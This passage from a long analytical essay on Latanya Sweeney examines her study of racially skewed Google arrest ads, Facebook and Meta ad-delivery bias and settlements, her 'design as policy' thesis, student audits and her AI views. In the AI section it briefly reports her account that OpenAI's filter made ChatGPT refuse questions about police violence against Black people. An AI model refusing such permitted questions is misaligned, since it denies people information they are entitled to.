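Of the 66 ads that Google showed for white names, 63 were for names on the Massachusetts list. Searches for 812 people with white names found only on the California list brought up three ads, while searches for 300 people with Black names found only on that list brought up 119. Sweeney says she searched for 1,373 names by hand and used a program for the other 812 (these add up to one more than the total). She does not say which names the program searched for, but the matching figure of 812 suggests they were the white names found only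 on the California list. Google may have shown fewer ads to a program than to a person, in which case race does not explain all of the shortage of ads for white names.

This does not undermine the Reuters result. Leaving out those 812 people lowers the arrest rate for white-identifying names on Reuters from 48% to 45%, which widens the racial gap.

Some accounts made the gap look much larger than it was. Harvard Gazette's *Seeking fairness in ads* (2013) compared arrest-ad rates of up to 95% for names like Darnell and Jermaine with about 25% for white-sounding names. The 95% was measured on Google and is near the top of the range for Black-identifying names, while the 25% is near the bottom of the range for white-identifying names on Reuters. Rates for single names are also unstable, so the group totals are more reliable. Sweeney's workshop abstract, *Racial Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*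 (2013), gives arrest-ad rates of 0% to 9% for Geoffrey, Brett, Kristen and Anne. Her full paper gives 29% to 69% for the same names on Reuters, and she does not explain the difference.

### Advertiser, platform or readers

Arrest rates are higher among Black Americans, but Sweeney argued that this did not make the ads accurate, because they appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for the name. Her examples support this. The company had arrest records for three women called Jill whose ads were neutral, but none for Latanya Farrell, whose ad suggested an arrest. However, she hand-picked these cases and did not report a comparison of ads with records across the whole sample. Higher arrest rates could also have influenced which ads readers clicked.

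MIT Technology Review's *Racism is Poisoning Online Ad Delivery, Says Harvard Professor* (2013) set out three possible causes from Sweeney's paper. Instant Checkmate could have supplied arrest ads mainly for Black-identifying names. Google's system could have been biased in some way. Readers could also have clicked on arrest ads more often when the name sounded Black, leading Google's software to show them more often. Sweeney also suggested that Google might have affected the results by storing recent ads for quick reuse, or that several causes might have combined.

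Both companies denied responsibility. Google said it "does not conduct any racial profiling" and that advertisers choose their own keywords. Instant Checkmate said it had no technology to connect a name with a race. Its founders had told Sweeney in December 2012 that they gave Google the same ad texts for groups of last names, without regard to first names.

If the founders were right, readers' clicks become the most likely explanation. The software could have produced the disparity without data on anyone's race if the arrest text drew more clicks beside some names than others. Sweeney also found that of 228 names with Instant Checkmate ads on both sites, 186 got different texts on each, so Google usually had several to choose from, which fits this explanation. But few people search for any one full name, so Google would have had to generalize from clicks on ads for other people with the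 same first name, and nobody outside Google could see whether it did.

In Freakonomics' *More on the Google AdWords Controversy*, a reader of the blog blamed a feature that automatically inserts the search term into an ad. That feature explains how Sweeney's name got into the heading, but not why "Arrested?" followed some names more often than others.

More searches would not have settled the question, because each possible cause could produce the same ads. An investigator needed to see the ad texts Instant Checkmate had submitted for each name and Google's record of clicks. Amit Datta and colleagues had the same problem in 2015, when they used their program AdFisher to simulate users and found that those listed as women saw fewer ads for high-paying jobs. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Discrimination and Opacity in Online Behavioral Advertising*, the advertiser was not sure why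 its ads had skewed toward men, but said it generally looked for executives over 45 who earned more than $100,000, which might have led Google's software to show the ads to men more often.

A press commentary preserved in the AI Incident Database dismissed the finding as unsurprising because the internet reflects a biased society. That may explain the ads, but it is a poor reason to leave them alone, since an employer who looks up an applicant sees the word "Arrested?" whatever its cause. Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024) suggest that such ads make applicants less likely to be hired. This is plausible, but Sweeney did not measure whether anyone lost a job because of the ads.

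### Sweeney's remedy

In the version published in *Communications of the ACM* in May 2013, Sweeney proposed a fix that would work whatever the cause. Google would identify legally protected groups (here by first name), choose which ads to monitor, and classify each ad's text as positive, negative or neutral. It would then compute a measure such as the adverse impact ratio and lower an ad's quality score when the result was bad. Ordinary targeting could continue, since, as Sweeney told the Harvard Gazette, nobody wants to show fishing rods to new mothers and diapers to fishermen.

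The proposal is practical, but the 80% threshold Sweeney suggested as an example is too lenient. On Reuters, changing five of the 291 arrest ads for Black-identifying names to neutral ones would have raised the ratio to 80%. Making the two groups equal would have required changing about 55. As she acknowledged, the rule would also allow Google to show arrest ads beside everyone's name, provided it did so about equally.

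By late March 2013 the ads had disappeared from Reuters but still appeared on other sites.

### The Facebook experiments

Researchers could learn more by buying the ads themselves. For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads and compared ads aimed at identical audiences. Because the targeting was the same, it could not explain any difference in who saw the ads.

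The advertiser's budget was one source of the skew. The same ad's audience was more than 55% men on a very low budget and less than 45% men on a high one. Ali and colleagues attribute this to competition, because an advertiser with a small budget loses the auctions for the users other advertisers value most.

The content of the ad mattered more. With the same targeting, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was up to 90% male and 72% white. Ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black. Audiences for housing ads ranged from about 51% to 72% Black.

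To test whether users' reactions caused the skew in delivery, the team made stereotypically male and female images almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could still read the picture. Facebook still delivered the ads differently, so its automated prediction of who would be interested was skewing delivery before anyone could react to the image. Facebook may well have based that prediction on earlier users' behavior, so the skew could have originated in society's biases.

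These experiments show that a platform can produce a racial skew that the advertiser did not ask for, which Sweeney could only suggest. They do not show what happened at Google in 2012. Ali and colleagues studied which people saw an ad, while Sweeney studied which ad appeared beside a name.

### The settlement with Meta

In 2019 Facebook settled five lawsuits by agreeing to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by race, gender or age. Northeastern University's *Facebook's ad delivery system still discriminates by race, gender, age* reported that ad delivery could remain skewed after the change, which removed advertisers' targeting options but did not alter Facebook's predictions.

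The US Department of Justice addressed ad delivery directly in June 2022, when it sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, under the Fair Housing Act and settled the case. Meta agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which waits until enough people have seen a housing ad and then compares their sex and estimated race with those of the audience the advertiser selected. If the two groups differ too much, the system adjusts Meta's bids for the ad. Meta later extended it to job and credit ads. In *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), Meta accepts that bias is a concern even when advertisers do not target anyone improperly, but notes that experts disagree about what fairness should mean in such a system.

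Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External evaluation of discrimination mitigation efforts in Meta's ad delivery*, found serious gaps in the settlement. The settlement counts how often an ad appears, not how many people see it, so showing an ad five times to one person counts the same as showing it once to five people. It also lets Meta reduce a disparity by showing an ad less often to the group that sees it more. If white users see a housing ad 600 times and Black users 400 times, Meta can cut the 600 to 400 without showing the ad to Black users more often. Meta could also comply while applying the system only to small advertisers. In tests with real ads, the system reduced disparities but raised the cost of reaching each person.

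The leveling-down problem also applies to Sweeney's remedy, but it is less serious there because showing fewer arrest ads benefits the people named in them, while showing fewer housing ads reduces people's opportunities.

### Disparate-impact law since 2025

The legal basis for such cases has become less secure. Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be illegal because it harms a protected group disproportionately, even if nobody intended the harm. The doctrine suits automated systems, where intent is hard to find. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on it as far as possible. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, one of the agencies behind the 80% benchmark, then told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September.

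An executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court upheld its use in housing cases in 2015, so private plaintiffs can still sue. They can also sue under state and local laws. In 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta under District of Columbia law, alleging that it steered for-profit college ads disproportionately to Black users, and a judge allowed the case to proceed. Court oversight of the 2022 Meta settlement was due to end in June 2026. Outside audits therefore matter more now than when federal agencies were actively bringing such cases.

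### Whether Sweeney was first

Algorithmic bias was identified decades before Sweeney's study, though she is sometimes credited with identifying it first. In the early 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a computer program to screen applicants. Its designer had modeled it on the decisions of earlier human selectors, and it marked down women and people with non-European names. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found in 1988 that the school had discriminated, and estimated that up to 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview as a result.

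In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished bias that comes from society, bias that comes from technical choices, and bias that emerges when people use a system in a new setting. If readers' clicks caused the pattern Sweeney found, it would be an example of the first kind.

An earlier experiment had also tested Google ads with racially distinctive names. HuffPost's *Racial and Economic Profiling in Google Ads* describes that experiment, which tried nine names with a few search terms. The sample was too small for firm conclusions, and the article called for larger studies. Sweeney carried one out, using more than 2,000 names and a statistical test, and published her data so others could check it.

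## Technology design as policy, from camcorders to AI

Sweeney came to see the hospital files and the arrest ads as two cases of the same problem. In each, a technical choice, such as which columns to leave in a file or which ad to favor, determined how much privacy or equal treatment people got. According to Quartz's *A Harvard professor thinks that tech’s true power comes from design*, she told a conference in New York in February 2018 that the design of technology is "really the new policy" and objected that people have to live by the decisions of designers they didn't elect. She calls such a society a technocracy, a word that usually means government by technical experts.

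In an undated interview with the Ford Foundation, she explained how designers end up with this power. A team trying to get a new technology such as voice recognition to work already has a hard problem and does not want to complicate it with social constraints. The company then has to make money from the product. By the time a conflict with the law appears, millions of units may be in use, and a change that would have been easy during design is expensive. Competitors copy whatever sells, including its flaws. Legislators rarely catch up because, in her view, policy takes years to change and technology takes months.

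### The camcorder without a mute button

Sweeney often illustrates technology design as policy with Sony's first camcorder, which went on sale in 1983 (she has also dated it to 1984). It recorded pictures and sound together and had no mute button. As she tells it, Americans were free to photograph people in public but needed consent to record conversations, so the device soon caused legal trouble. A woman in Pennsylvania strapped a camcorder to her child to record mistreatment on the school bus, and police arrested her for illegal wiretapping. Sweeney says that Pennsylvania now requires video recording on all its school buses, and that the change happened without debate because of the missing button. Smartphone makers copied the design, and phones still record video with sound.

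Sweeney's summary is about right for Pennsylvania but too simple for most of the country. Congress passed the federal wiretap law in 1968, 15 years before the camcorder, and it allows a recording if one participant in the conversation consents. Pennsylvania passed a stricter law in 1978 that requires everyone's consent. Both laws protect face-to-face speech only when the speaker can reasonably expect that nobody is recording it.

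The missing button does not explain the arrest either, because the mother wanted evidence of what was happening on the bus and might well have left the sound on. A hidden tape recorder could also have broken the same law. Sweeney gives no name or date for the case, so it is hard to check. Her description of the later law also seems to be wrong. In 2014 Pennsylvania amended its wiretap law to let school boards record sound on buses if they adopt a policy and post notices. The amendment does not require cameras.

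Later cases fit her argument better. In 2010 Maryland prosecutors charged a motorcyclist, Anthony Graber, under the state's wiretap law because his helmet camera had recorded a state trooper's voice during a traffic stop. A judge threw out the wiretap charges. Boston police had arrested Simon Glik in 2007 for recording an arrest on his phone, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that he had a constitutional right to film officers in public. By then millions of people carried cameras that recorded sound automatically, and laws written for hidden microphones applied to bystanders. Camcorders and later devices made an old rule so easy to break that courts and legislatures had to make exceptions.

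Quartz's comparison of two health devices is a clearer example. Sleep Number beds sent data about their owners' sleep to the company, whose user agreement claimed "complete and sole ownership" of it. The Apple Watch kept activity data on the owner's watch or phone. US law allowed both designs, so each company's design determined who held the data.

### Winner's and Lessig's earlier versions

The idea that design can work like law is older than Sweeney's career. The political theorist Langdon Winner compared technical innovations to acts of legislation in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* His best-known example was the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. Their builder, Robert Moses, was said to have made them too low for buses to keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from a public beach. The sociologist Bernward Joerges disputed this in 1999, partly because the parkways were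 closed to buses anyway.

Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester is closer to Sweeney's concerns, because nobody plotted to drive out small growers. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that only large farms could afford, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973.

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, applied a similar idea to the internet in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). He argued that four forces regulate behavior: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning how something is built. Online, the architecture is software, so whoever writes the code controls what people can do. Lessig also stressed that governments can regulate the code. In 1994, for example, Congress required US phone companies to build networks that police could wiretap.

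Sweeney's thesis adds little to these as theory, and Lessig's version is more careful because it leaves room for law to shape design. Her contribution is a method of finding a design decision that may conflict with a particular law or public value, then running a simple experiment to check whether it does.

### Her year at the Federal Trade Commission

In 2014 Sweeney took leave from Harvard to serve as chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. One problem she worked on was stores tracking shoppers through their phones. She told the Harvard Kennedy School (2021) that a phone looking for wifi networks constantly broadcast an identifying number so that it could connect without delay. A store with three receivers could use that signal to work out where customers were standing, what they looked at longest and whether they went to the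 register.

The FTC was considering whether stores should need customers' permission or merely let them opt out. Sweeney and her colleagues looked for changes to the phone instead. The phone could keep changing its number, as Apple's phones now do, or have a button that quickly turned off the signal. A changing number protects people even in stores that would ignore a rule. But it leaves the decision to Apple, and Sweeney objects to that kind of unelected power.

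Sweeney was impressed by the FTC's staff but not by their tools. In a debate on March 17, 2026, transcribed in the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* (2026), she said they knew how to police physical stores but that their ability to test and regulate online was "totally non-existent". That is an exaggeration, because the FTC fined Google $22.5 million in 2012 for tracking users of Apple's Safari browser after telling them it would not, and Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for privacy violations. But those cases punished companies for breaking promises or earlier settlements, and did not require companies in general to test products before release, which is what Sweeney wants.

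### Experiments by Sweeney's students

Back at Harvard, Sweeney taught a course that students called the "save the world" class. Each year the students worked on five real problems, designed an experiment for each, and took the results to the press, government and companies. She also founded *Technology Science*, an online journal that began publishing in 2015. It gave such work an outlet, which she had lacked when journals kept rejecting her re-identification studies. It is less independent than most journals, however, because Sweeney, its editor, taught many of its authors.

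In one of its first papers, Keyon Vafa and three other Harvard students checked what the Princeton Review, a test-preparation company, charged for online tutoring in different ZIP codes. The same 24-hour package cost from $6,600 to $8,400. Reporters at ProPublica built on this work and found that Asian customers were almost twice as likely as others to get a higher price, even in some poorer neighborhoods. The company said its prices reflected costs and competition in each region. Regional pricing could produce the disparity even if the company never considered race, and neither study showed that it had.

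Sweeney, Ji Su Yoo and Jinyan Zang studied the websites where voters could update their registrations. According to the Harvard Kennedy School's summary, the sites of 35 states and Washington, DC, were vulnerable in 2016 to impostors who had a few personal details, most of them publicly searchable or for sale. An impostor could change a voter's address, which would remove the voter from the list at their usual polling place. They estimated that changing 1% of registrations across those states and DC would cost roughly $10,000 to $25,000. Sweeney later gave a figure of $9,000.

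The team did not submit any false changes, so it could not measure how many the states would have caught, for example by writing to the voter. Sweeney also overstated the likely damage when she said in 2021 that most states do not count provisional ballots, which people can cast when their names are missing from the list. Election offices fully or partly counted about 70% of provisional ballots in 2016. Her concern is more justified for this attack, because many states reject ballots cast in the wrong precinct.

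In 2019, Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, ran an experiment on a live government website. Idaho wanted to change its Medicaid program, which provides health coverage for people with low incomes, and the federal government had asked for public comments. Weiss trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on comments from past consultations. His program then submitted 1,001 machine-written comments in four days, 55% of the 1,810 the government received. In a separate test, people did no better than chance at telling such comments from human ones. Weiss told the agency what he had done so that it could disregard the machine-written comments.

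Agencies are supposed to weigh the arguments in comments, not count them, so many fake comments need not change a decision. They can still bury real comments or mislead officials about what patients have experienced. Weiss used a model that is crude by current standards, so the weakness he found is now easier to exploit.

### The Public Interest Tech Lab

Sweeney had more problems to work on than her classes could take on, so in 2021 she founded the Public Interest Tech Lab at the Harvard Kennedy School with $3 million from the Ford Foundation. Public interest technology means building, testing and governing technology to serve the public rather than a client or shareholder. The lab developed tools, did research and helped students and scholars elsewhere run their own experiments.

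One of its tools, VoteFlare, was a response to the voter registration study. It monitors a voter's registration and sends a text, call or email if anything changes. The team piloted it in Georgia's runoff election after the 2020 vote and used it again in the 2022 Texas primary. Another project, MyDataCan, stores a copy of the data apps collect about a person in an account the person controls. In 2021 Sweeney said it was too early to tell whether MyDataCan would change the market.

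It is unclear whether the lab is still operating. In March 2026 the American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2026) listed Sweeney as the lab's director. The Shorenstein Center, which housed the lab, now describes her as the lab's former director but does not name a successor or mention a closure.

### Sweeney's views on AI

Sweeney is not opposed to AI. On Being's *Latanya Sweeney — On Shaping Technology to Human Purpose* (2023) said, in its own words rather than hers, that generative AI was equally exciting and alarming from her point of view, which fits what she has said since. When asked in the March 2026 debate about life in 2030, she said she hoped to have AI agents that could negotiate purchases and attend meetings for her. Harvard Gazette's *Latanya Sweeney on Time magazine's list of 100 Most Influential People* (2025) credits her with co-writing a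 framework that would let smaller companies pool data to build AI tools without compromising privacy.

Most of the harms she stresses are ones she had already studied in older technology. In the debate she recalled that her class had spent a semester questioning ChatGPT after it became popular and had found its answers racist and sexist. She said OpenAI then added a filter that went too far and stopped the chatbot from answering questions about police violence against Black people. She gave no figures for either problem. She also worried about people's ability to find truthful information and sustain a democracy. The Dartmouth Review's *Latanya Sweeney on the Technocracy*, a student reporter's account of one of her talks, adds a concern that AI isolates people in echo chambers, but it mixes her views with the reporter's.

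Above all, Sweeney demands that AI products obey existing law. Companies should have to show that their hiring tools don't violate employment law and that their tools for credit decisions don't violate credit law. She wants each AI agent to come with a warranty and a compliance statement, as a household appliance does. She wants companies to run the tests themselves, since they have the access and the money, and even her unpaid undergraduates have found faults from outside.

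Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, disagreed with her on the panel. He argued that companies cannot test for everything before release, because large models develop abilities nobody anticipated, and that companies fix problems quickly once people find them. He also said AI companies are already subject to US law and should be held accountable if they break it. Sweeney replied that people build products with warranties all the time. She cited Facebook, which promised to fix discriminatory housing ads. She said her students showed that the fix was worse than the original, but she did not name the study. The Northeastern research on Facebook's ad delivery supports a weaker claim, that discrimination could continue after the company changed its system.

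Schmidt is right that no test can cover everything a general chatbot might do. But a warranty only requires the seller to pay when the product fails, not to foresee every failure. Testing is also much easier for a specific use. An employer can compare how often a hiring tool recommends men and women without knowing everything else the model can do.

New York City has tried something close to Sweeney's compliance statements. Since 2023 it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an annual bias audit. When researchers checked 391 employers, they found only 18 audits. Employers could decide for themselves whether the law covered their software, so a missing audit did not prove a violation. Sweeney's statements would need a clearer rule for when they are required and an agency willing to enforce it.

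Enforcing existing law also works only where a law applies, and some of the harms Sweeney describes would need new rules. She has called the arrest ads a violation of the Civil Rights Act, but that act mainly covers employers, federally funded programs and places such as hotels and restaurants. It is not obvious which part would prohibit placing a misleading ad beside someone's name.

In 2021 Sweeney told the Kennedy School that government was slow to deal with gradual problems and that she expected more from the market, where companies could compete by guaranteeing that their products would not cause particular harms. She supported new policies too, but thought it unrealistic to expect them to solve the problem. She also wanted universities to train engineers and managers to look for social conflicts while still designing a product.

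Sweeney has said very little about extreme risks from AI. In the 2026 debate she acknowledged "questions about existential harms in the future" before turning to harms that are already happening. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called at the same event for a treaty against building AI smarter than humans, and she did not respond to the proposal. She has made no known statement on pausing AI development or on special rules for the most capable models, and her focus on present harms is not evidence of a position on either.

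### Access, timing and who sets the rules

Outside experiments like those of Sweeney's students usually come too late to prevent harm, because researchers cannot test a product until they can use it. Sweeney complained about this in the debate, and it is why she wants companies to do the testing. Outside tests can still be quick and effective. In 2015 Aran Khanna, a Harvard student, released a browser extension that mapped the locations people were sharing through Facebook Messenger, often without realizing it. Nine days later Facebook gave users more control in an update it said it had been working on for months. It also withdrew Khanna's internship offer.

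Companies can make such work harder or stop it. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were using data from volunteers to study political ads. Facebook cited its privacy obligations to the FTC, but an FTC official publicly rejected that explanation. The European Union now gives approved researchers a legal way to get data from the largest platforms, but the US has no general equivalent.

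Sweeney's lab also used roughly 20,000 images of internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, took with her phone. The team removed names, compiled a glossary of company jargon and sorted the documents by topic for researchers. Unlike outside tests, leaked documents can reveal what a company knew and which changes it rejected. But they depend on someone taking a serious personal risk, and they soon go out of date.

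A deeper problem for the thesis is that designers often follow law and markets instead of leading them. Future Hindsight's *Technocracy and the Social Contract* (2021) summarizes Sweeney's criticism of Section 230, the US law that generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. If that protection shaped how platforms work, Congress helped set the rules. Facebook limited the targeting of housing ads because civil rights groups sued it. Sweeney herself said in the debate that AI is "wrapped in a business model" and that Facebook's real customers are its advertisers.

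That concession makes it misleading to call designers the new policymakers. An engineer at an advertising company has limited freedom to build a product that collects less data, however well a university has trained her. Executives and investors have more freedom, and they respond to what customers will pay for and what courts will punish. Sweeney's warranties would affect them directly by making harm expensive, so warranties are a more promising remedy than teaching designers to anticipate harm.
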